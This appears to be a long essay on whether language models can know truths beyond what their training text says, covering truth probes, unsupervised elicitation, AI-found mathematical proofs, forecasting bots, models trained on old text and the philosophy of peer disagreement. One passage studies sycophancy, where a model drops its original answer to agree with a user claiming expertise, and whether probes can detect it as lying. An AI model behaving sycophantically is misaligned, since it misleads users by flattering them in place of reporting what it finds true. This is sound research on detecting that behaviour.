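Labels limit a probe to statements that people can already judge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by relying on logic. They took yes-or-no questions and wrote out each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Exactly one version is correct. If a probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, its penalty for that question is

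(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, discourages the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. The total penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The method searches for the direction with the lowest average penalty, without using the right answers.

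Across five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy remained high, at 83.8%. This is good evidence that a model can contain a right answer and still output a wrong one.

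The penalty doesn't show which end of the direction represents true, because it stays the same if every probability is reversed. Truth discovery has the same ambiguity. The researchers used whichever reading was more accurate. They point out that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the true end, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are, and this rule would fail if true and false were swapped.

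But many features other than truth also satisfy the consistency condition. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a statement is either "true and commonly believed" or not, so the two probabilities add up to 1, just as they do for "true" and "not true". A probe could equally well track what most people believe. If it gave "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.98 and the denial 0.02, its penalty would be only 0.0004, the same as if the two were swapped. Testing for more laws of logic would rule out some of these features. Majority opinion, for instance, can contradict itself when different majorities believe different things. But a textbook that is wrong and never contradicts itself would pass every such test.

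In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved an even more general result. For any division of the questions into two groups, a probe can have a penalty of zero while tracking only which group a question is in. Such a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and does the opposite for "no".

Such a probe exists, but the search won't necessarily find it, so they ran experiments with movie reviews. Normally the search finds a direction that separates favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. When they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each example, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated the two words instead. In a more realistic test, they added random opinions from a character called Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes tracked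 her opinions instead of the reviews.

The experiment shows that a search for a consistent pattern can return what a respected person said, which is a serious problem if the purpose is to correct respected people's mistakes. It doesn't show that models lack a representation of the right answer, because the difference between good and bad reviews was still visible in the activations, though less prominent than Alice's opinion.

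### Evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark's results are the best reply to the skeptics. The two researchers used only simple, uncontroversial statements and tested whether probes trained on one subject worked on another. In Llama-2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and similar statements using "smaller", were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the wording could explain this result. A classifier given only the words scored 49%, compared with 97% for the probes.

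The same recheck also shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on its training statements. Probes trained only on "larger" statements correctly classified only 7% of "smaller" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the bigger model. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model may have learned whether the first number exceeds the second, which makes a "larger" statement true but a "smaller" statement false. Training on both kinds of statement rules out this shortcut.

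Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction only separates likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. On some sets of statements like this one, where likely statements tend to be false, probes trained to recognize likely text did worse than chance at telling true from false. Truth probes did much better on average, so they can't be detecting probability alone.

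To test whether the model uses the truth direction, the researchers changed the model's activations while it labeled statements as true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements exactly like true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the direction to false statements scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97. A direction trained only on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same tests, so some of the effect may have little to do with truth.

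This answers the objection about likely text fairly well, but not the one about popular belief. Nearly everyone who has an opinion about Paris's location is correct, so a direction representing what is commonly believed would give the same results. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief.

### What newer probes have found

Later work suggests that models have several truth-related directions, which vary by layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements. But in layers 4 to 10 they got nearly all the negated statements backward, and they handled both kinds well only in the middle layers. Some of the failures with negation in earlier studies may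 therefore have come from probing too early in the model. This doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used some of the last layers.

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require calculation, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or a count of how many cities in a list are in Germany. The model separated the true ones from the false ones only in later layers, and probes transferred less well. Truth directions were most reliable for facts a model can recall, which are also the facts its corpus is most likely to state explicitly.

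A model may also lack the information to judge a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested such cases in 16 models, using statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often confidently classified these as true or false. The researchers built a probe that adds a third category, "neither", and uses every word of a statement instead of only the last token. It worked better and transferred better to other subjects. Changing the models' activations along its truth direction had a standardized effect of 0.439 on the correct answer, compared with 0.155 for Marks and Tegmark's type of probe.

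They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not simply opposites. A measure of how many separate directions the two form came to 1.93, where 1 would mean they lie on a single line. The middle claim needs something like the "neither" category, because a system has to recognize when its sources don't settle a question. This is easy with "Staakess" because the name is strange, but harder with the exact year the lighthouse was first lit, because every word in that question is familiar.

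Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, events in fiction, and ethics. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But the probes mostly failed to detect sycophantic answers, where a model drops its original answer to agree with the user, and scored about 0.55. In a typical case, the user claims a doctorate in mathematics and names a preferred answer.

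Post-training seems partly responsible for the weak transfer to sycophancy. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before post-training and 0.62 afterward. A probe trained on every kind of example together did well on all of them, including sycophancy, so the activations contain the relevant information. But that probe needed labeled examples of sycophancy, and people can't correctly label claims that everyone gets wrong.

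Ying and colleagues treat these answers as lies, but the model's internal estimate of the right answer may also have changed, since a claim by someone with a doctorate is some evidence. In that case there would be no lie for a probe to detect. The model would be treating what a confident person says as the truth internally as well as in its output.

### Misconceptions and surprising truths

Testing whether a model represents truth or popular belief requires questions on which popular belief is wrong. The best-known collection is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, which many people mistakenly think causes arthritis. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest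 models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned the popular falsehoods better.

Those scores are out of date. Full Fact's daily questions suggest that current chatbots are much better with well-known falsehoods. TruthfulQA can no longer show much about new models, because its questions and answers have been online since 2021 and are probably in many training corpora. It also never separated truth from expert opinion. Experts have already corrected any misconception famous enough to appear in such a test, so a model that tracked the consensus of qualified sources would score well.

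Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used surprising truths as well as misconceptions. They tested OLMo3 and Apertus repeatedly during next-token prediction, using versions that the models' developers had saved at many points in training and published. Each prompt began with statements labeled true or false, in which the true statements sounded true and the false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", sounded false. The model then had to label one of 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, or one of 277 misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

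During training, the models switched back and forth between labeling the statements by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. More training therefore did not steadily improve their ability to tell the two apart.

The researchers found the same behavior in other tests, and in a subtraction test it appeared and disappeared suddenly. The answers to the example problems happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the next problem broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these problems right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests were stable throughout.

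A single further training step barely changed the results, so the swings weren't just random noise between steps. Averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. Larger models gave the general answer more often. When the researchers chose further training data to favor one way of answering the subtraction problems, the model settled on it, which supports their explanation.

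A model that labels "Frogs are reptiles" as true may still contain the information that frogs are amphibians. The labeled examples in the prompt fit "true" and "sounds true" equally well, so they didn't show which rule to follow, just as the vault's training data didn't favor the translator over the simulator. The study is therefore better evidence that models represent both truth and what sounds true than that they repeatedly forget facts. It also tested models before post-training, which might make them follow one rule more reliably. But a researcher who had tested only one saved version could have concluded either that the model tracks truth or that it doesn't, depending on which version they tested.

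### Training a model to agree with itself

If a model contains both features, perhaps its developers can train it to output the truth without telling it which answers are true. Jiaxin Wen had also led an earlier study that tried this. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of claims in such a way that each label was easy to predict from the others. They called this mutual predictability. A set of labels gets the score

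*α* × the sum, over all claims, of log *P*(this claim's label | this claim and all the other labeled claims) − the number of contradictions,

where *α* sets how much predictability counts against contradictions. The model supplies the probabilities after processing the other claims and their labels as examples. Two different answers to the same math problem, both labeled true, count as a contradiction. Without this second part, a program could get a high score by labeling everything true.

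The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck with a bad start. Finally, the developers train the model on the labels it has produced.

The results were so good that the researchers at first suspected a mistake, and one of them repeated the work with different code and a different model. On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to math problems, the method did as well as training on the correct answers. It was right 80% of the time when judging which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. The team also used the method in place of human labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained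 with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

The most important result here is from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions on which popular belief is unreliable. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the search produced labels about as useful as the correct ones. If it had settled on popular belief, the labels would often have been wrong. This supports the optimists' view, though the test may have been in the model's training data, and the method did somewhat worse with an 8-billion-parameter model.

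The method can only find a distinction that is already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun.

A consistent set of errors could also score higher than the truth. Suppose there are 100 medical claims. If the labels follow the truth, the model gives each label a probability of 0.90 based on the others, and the log probabilities sum to 100 × ln 0.90, or −10.5. If the labels follow an outdated textbook whose errors all fit one theory, each has a probability of 0.95, and the sum is −5.1. The textbook's labels score higher, and checking for contradictions doesn't help because they contain none. Coherence among labels, like coherence among witnesses' reports, is evidence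 of truth only if the labels or reports depend on the facts.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of when such methods work. It shows that mutual predictability, debate between copies of a model and several other techniques are all roughly ways to make a model's outputs as probable as possible when taken together. They succeed if the original model already approximates the process that produced the data well. These techniques need no labels for the new task, but they depend on what the model learned from its corpus.

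For most of the twentieth century, medical texts blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was a major cause. Given its other labels, a model trained only on the earlier texts would probably have predicted "false" more easily than "true" for "Bacteria cause ulcers." Training it to make its answers consistent with each other would then have removed any correct answers it still gave.

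## True answers that no source states

Marshall and Warren needed new evidence from patients to show what causes ulcers, but some truths that no text states can be reached by reasoning alone.

A truth is reported if at least one document in the corpus states it. It is derivable if no document states it but it follows, certainly or very probably, from what the documents do state. It is observation-dependent if nobody could establish it without looking at the world again. For example, a railway timetable reports that a train leaves York at 9:05 and reaches London at 11:00. Anyone can derive from this that the journey takes 115 minutes, even if nobody has written that down. Finding out whether today's train was late requires a new observation.

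The middle claim covers both reported and derivable truths, because the corpus contains enough evidence to establish either kind. If language models could only repeat the consensus, they would reach derivable truths only by luck.

### Asking about Copernicus in 1543

Suppose someone in 1543 has a chatbot trained on a huge collection of Latin church texts. Nicolaus Copernicus has just published a book in which the earth goes around the sun, and she asks the chatbot whether he is right. Almost every text in the collection that mentions the matter puts the earth at rest in the center of the universe, so if the chatbot repeats the consensus, it will answer no.

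But a plain yes would have gone beyond the evidence. Copernicus's system did not predict the planets' positions clearly better than the older system of Ptolemy. It was also partly wrong, since he built the orbits out of circles and they are really ellipses. And if the earth moves, nearby stars should seem to shift over the year, which nobody had seen. (They do shift, but too little to notice without a good telescope.)

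If the corpus included the astronomical texts of the time, the chatbot could still have derived a strong argument for Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, each planet travels on a small circle whose center travels on a larger one around the earth. For every planet, one of these two motions keeps pace with the sun, and the theory doesn't explain why. If the earth circles the sun, we watch every planet from a moving earth, so the earth's yearly motion shows up in each planet's apparent path. Ptolemy needed a separate coincidence for each planet, which counts against his system for the same reason that adjustable parameters count against a theory.

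The best answer in 1543 was therefore that Copernicus might well be right, but the existing records did not settle the question. It would also have described the kind of observation that might. In 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the moon, which is impossible in Ptolemy's arrangement. But Tycho Brahe had proposed a compromise, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth, that predicts the same phases. Direct evidence that the earth moves came only in the 1720s, when James Bradley measured a different and much larger yearly shift in the stars, caused by the earth's speed, which nobody could have measured by reasoning from existing texts.

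### Connecting facts from separate documents

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson found a medical hypothesis by reading two sets of papers whose authors rarely cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and makes platelets, the cells that start clots, less likely to clump. The other reported thicker blood and clumping platelets in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and painful in the cold. Swanson found no paper that suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil, so he suggested it himself. In a small trial three years later, fish oil helped people with primary Raynaud's tolerate cold for longer, but not people whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

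Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge", though "knowledge" slightly overstates how certain they are. When each step of an argument is uncertain, the conclusion is even less certain. If two independent steps each have a 70% chance of holding, both hold only 49% of the time. The papers gave Swanson good reason to suspect that fish oil would help, but researchers needed a trial to find out which patients it helped.

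Swanson had the papers in front of him, but a model answering from memory has to connect facts from documents it processed separately in training. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested it by training models on the distances between a code-named city and various known cities. Suppose the hidden city is 344 kilometers from London and 878 from Berlin. Only Paris and a spot in the North Sea fit, and a distance of 1,106 kilometers from Rome rules out the sea. None of the three distances identifies the city alone. After training on many such statements, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it without writing out any reasoning. This kind of inference was unreliable when the hidden fact was complicated, especially in smaller models.

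In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can also use facts from their training to explain something new. They invented three chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of its replies. Then they showed the models a conversation in which the replies followed one of the three patterns, and asked them to name the chatbot.

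GPT-4o named Pangolin more often after German replies than without them, so it had connected the replies to a description from its training. But it did poorly on the other two chatbots, and it named Axolotl less often after replies full of vowels than after no replies. GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three. Both models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot, but describing it is less impressive because the behavior was visible in the conversation.

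These experiments show that models can infer unstated facts from stated ones, but not reliably when they work from memory. A chatbot that can search and reason at length is in a better position, much like Swanson's, because it can retrieve both sets of papers and write out the connection.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics has the purest examples of derivable truth, because a theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has proved it. A valid proof also establishes a theorem even if every expert expected it to be false.

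*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of results by AI systems and their users. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models.

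Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that repeated the consensus would have given the right answer without a proof. Other results contradicted a leading authority, as when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. Zhang (2026) recounts this in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's.

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which might be found by trying many cases until one works. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that models can also find proofs of difficult statements.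 One of his examples is about groups of people in which every two people are joined by a line in one of several colors. With two colors, any group of six must include three people who are all joined by lines of the same color. An OpenAI model proved that the number of people needed to guarantee such a group of three grows faster than exponentially as the number of colors increases. No finite list of examples could prove this, because the claim covers every number of colors.

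The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague tested whether models could solve problems whose answers weren't in their training text. They asked other physicists for minor unpublished findings, each of which would take a top researcher about a day to work out. Leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results that Raju presented in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The models can't have copied the solutions, since nobody had published them, but they may have known similar ones.

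### What the corpus contributed

The published literature did supply many of the methods. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite trick, which is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended it in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart". Nobody had used the trick to solve these problems before.

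Next-token prediction can teach a model many such tricks, but Krestnikov's experiments suggest that it doesn't reliably teach a model to prefer valid reasoning to a consistent error. Reinforcement learning can help because it makes successful attempts at checkable problems more likely, and an invalid method gets no reward, however many documents use it.

If a checker can recognize correct answers, search can find ones that the model rarely produces. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. In 3,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the checker can pick it out from the failures. By contrast, a single correct page among conflicting websites is of little use unless the system can tell that it is correct.

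Proof checkers do not seem to have been needed for the ten major results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the list price of an existing model, according to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model found the arguments first and then translated them into a form that a program could check, so it could apparently tell good arguments from bad ones well enough on its own. For the October release, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result, which is too little for the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of these results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest came from training and how much from search.

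### What a proof checker checks

About 45% of the 722 papers in the October release came with code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that a reader still has to check that the code proves the right theorem.

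Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean can easily forget that Lean's natural numbers include zero. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a properly written statement but reject any attempted proof. Mistakes are more dangerous when they produce a true statement that is easier to prove than the intended one.

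For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The code therefore does not confirm the full result, and OpenAI had not said that it did.

Checking a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a huge theorem that mathematicians had proved decades earlier. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

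Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether a proof is valid, though a bug in 2026 affected its reliability. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. Neither checking the proof nor confirming the statement's meaning requires a majority of sources to agree or anyone to make a new observation.

### Predicting what researchers will find

In the empirical sciences, a model can sometimes predict a result that its training text doesn't contain. Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues tested this in 2024 with BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts from recent neuroscience papers. One abstract in each pair was real, and in the other an expert had changed the result but not the background or methods. For example, an increase in a brain region's activity might be changed to a decrease. The models chose the version to which they assigned a higher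 probability as text. They were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human experts and 50% for guessing.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the results, without the background and methods, so they were using the description of the experiment. They were also right more often when they gave one version a much higher probability than the other, which makes the predictions more useful.

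BrainBench shows that the literature contains information about experiments it does not describe. However, choosing between two results is much easier than predicting one from scratch, and a model could do well by learning what usually happens in neuroscience, even if it missed the surprises. The models also chose the wrong result in about one pair in five, and identifying those errors required doing the experiments.

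Forecasting tests this ability on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read about the outcome. The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

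| Period | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93.5% of the time by chance. Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. Other comparisons also put AI close to skilled forecasters. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he reversed his view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but he also cites the independent Forecasting Research Institute, which found in July that AI had probably matched skilled people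 on the institute's own test.

Combining more bots made the forecasts worse. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.3, but a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Metaculus had to select good bots as well as average their forecasts, just as the truth discovery programs did better with a few good websites than with all 55. It could select the best bots because events had shown which ones were accurate.

Even an excellent forecaster usually can't know the outcome in advance. If the available evidence supports a 70% chance that a government will fall by June, 70% is the best forecast, but the forecaster still has to wait to find out whether it falls. These results show that models can weigh evidence about as well as skilled people when there is no consensus to copy, but not that the text contains the truth about the future.

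### Models that have read only old books

BrainBench and the forecasting contests test predictions only a short way ahead. Researchers have begun to train models on old text alone to test whether they can reach later discoveries from earlier writing. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

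*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 does not work reliably, because later knowledge can still influence its answers. Training a model from scratch on only text from before the cutoff avoids this problem in principle. One of the largest such models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers avoided using modern AI software to read the scanned pages, because it can insert present-day facts into old documents.

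Some knowledge from after a model's cutoff date still gets into the model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One test measures how improbable a short description of each event, along with its year, is under the model. The improbability should rise for events after the cutoff, and it did, though the rise began shortly before the cutoff. The other test uses direct questions about the events. A correct answer shows that the model learned some history if the event came before the cutoff, but suggests a leak if it came after.

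Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used the first kind of test on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Events after 1930 were more surprising to the model, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and the surprise leveled off after that. They also gave such models a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new ones. One model trained without any text about digital computers produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts at a problem. This is a small example of a model doing something that no text in its corpus described, though the examples in the prompt helped.

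The tests on physics have gone less well. According to Zhang, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it evidence that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. One response about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of the time, though, the model only imitated the physics writing of its period. Levine's team had a different problem with their 1930 model, which sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Some of the old documents had wrong dates, and digitization had introduced errors.

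Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that the obstacle is more fundamental. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he divides discovery into induction, which finds general patterns in many examples; deduction, which derives consequences from premises; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's axioms could plausibly have worked out their consequences, but argues that it could not have made the "jump" to the axioms themselves. He thinks a model would first need a way to simulate the physical world.

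An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, which Zhang also describes, gives Zahavy's view some support. They trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. But Mullainathan considers the disproof of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. Imran and colleagues' result with Pangolin is also a kind of abduction, but the model only had to choose among three explanations it had already learned, whereas Einstein had to invent one.

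The historical models are small and trained on far less text than a leading model of 2026, and nobody can write more text from before 1911. Their failures are therefore weak evidence that a more capable system would fail. When they succeed, researchers need to check that no later text leaked into the training data.

Inventing general relativity would not have been enough to know that it was true, either. Mercury's strange orbit was already on record and strongly supported the theory. But the theory also predicted how much the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers had to photograph stars during the 1919 eclipse to test that prediction.

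### Training a model to question its corpus

In all these tests, someone gave the model a problem. An ordinary chatbot asked about Copernicus may never question what it learned. One group of researchers has used the Copernicus example to define "truth-seeking" as a model's ability to challenge its own learned beliefs through reasoning. This is narrower than honesty, since a model that has learned only the church's view could honestly repeat it.

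They could not measure this ability directly, because it is hard to say in general when a belief deserves to be challenged. They measured several ways of failing at it, such as hiding confusion behind technical detail, avoiding unwelcome conclusions and applying familiar ideas where they don't fit. Another language model judged these three, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of human annotators.

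One test for confirmation bias requires neither a judge nor known correct answers. A rational reader's starting opinion should not predict which way new arguments will move her. If a model's estimates that start at 70% tend to end at 80% after it has reasoned, and those that start at 30% tend to end at 20%, the reasoning is only reinforcing its initial estimates. Models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting events and at predicting academic reviewers' verdicts.

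They also extended Wen and colleagues' measure of mutual predictability to longer answers. The extended measure correlated strongly with the models' positions in a public ranking, but that ranking reflects which answers users prefer.

Improvements on one measure rarely carried over to others. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time, and none of these attempts made forecasts more accurate. Similarly, instructions that improved forecasts were no more likely than others to improve predictions of academic reviews. The researchers call the study preliminary, and it used fairly old models, but it gives little reason to think that "truth-seeking" is a single skill that developers can train once and use everywhere.

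One method did improve the model considerably on new subjects and on other measures. The researchers listed the considerations in a human answer and rewarded the model for each one it mentioned, without penalizing it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. The model seemed to become better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at judging them. Asked about Copernicus's theory, such a model might have mentioned both the planets' shared yearly motion and the lack of an observed shift in the stars, and still weighed them badly.

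Forecasts became more accurate when the researchers rewarded the model according to what had happened. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. The model learned to match its confidence to its accuracy and to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Combining this reward with the training on considerations worked poorly, which the researchers had not expected.

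## Expert disagreement and what to conclude from it

Experts who have weighed the same considerations often still disagree, which raises the question of what a system trained on all their writing should conclude. Their disagreement might be a reason to believe neither side, or it might be a fact only about the experts that leaves the evidence unchanged. Philosophers have argued about this since the early 2000s, mostly using cases much simpler than a scientific controversy.

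### Two diners and a bill

Epistemic peers are people who are equally well placed to answer a question. Kelly (2006) uses the term for people who have seen the same evidence and arguments and are equal in virtues such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness. In the standard example, from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends, here called Ana and Ben, add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill, split it and round up to the nearest dollar. They have often done this in their heads, and when they disagreed, they checked with a calculator and found each of them right equally often. Tonight Ana gets $43 and Ben gets $45.

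Even most opponents of Christensen's general view agree that Ana should now be much less confident of $43. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before doing the sum, Ana thought that she and Ben were equally likely to be right if they disagreed.
2. In judging which of them made the mistake, she should not rely on the calculation in dispute.
3. Nothing else she knows favors either of them.
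4. She should therefore think the two answers about equally likely.

Christensen calls the second premise Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Without it, Ana could dismiss Ben's answer by saying "The answer is $43, so Ben is wrong", and an amateur could dismiss a whole profession in the same way.

In the hardest case for Independence, Ana works out the bill on paper, repeats it on a calculator, and gets $43 every time. Ben says he did the same and got $45. Most people think Ana can stick to her answer, and her only reason seems to be her own calculation. Christensen replies that she has another reason. Two careful people with calculators almost never disagree about a simple sum, so something odd has happened, and perhaps one of them is joking, lying or drunk. Ana can rule out most of these explanations for herself but not for Ben. She could have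 reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so her reason doesn't depend on the answer being $43.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view. When Ana learns that Ben disagrees with her, she should be as confident that she is right as she would have been, before thinking the question through, about a disagreement in those circumstances. If she could instead be 70% confident in her own answer every time they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude without checking any answers that she was better at arithmetic than Ben. The circumstances matter because some answers are absurd. If Ana calculates her share of a modest dinner as $28 and Ben says $280, she can favor her own answer, because she would have said in advance that an answer that seems crazy to her is probably wrong.

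Defenders of the steadfast view think people may sometimes keep their original opinion. On one version, the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. If two forecasters put the chance of rain at 70% and 68%, and each already considered the other's figure reasonable, neither has a reason to change after discovering the difference. This is plausible for small differences in judgment, but it doesn't help with a bill that has only one right answer. On another version, whoever reasoned correctly should keep her answer and the other person should switch. An obvious objection is that a wrong calculation can feel just like a right one, so Ana can't tell whether she is the one who should switch. Defenders can reply that a standard may be correct even if people can't always tell whether they have met it.

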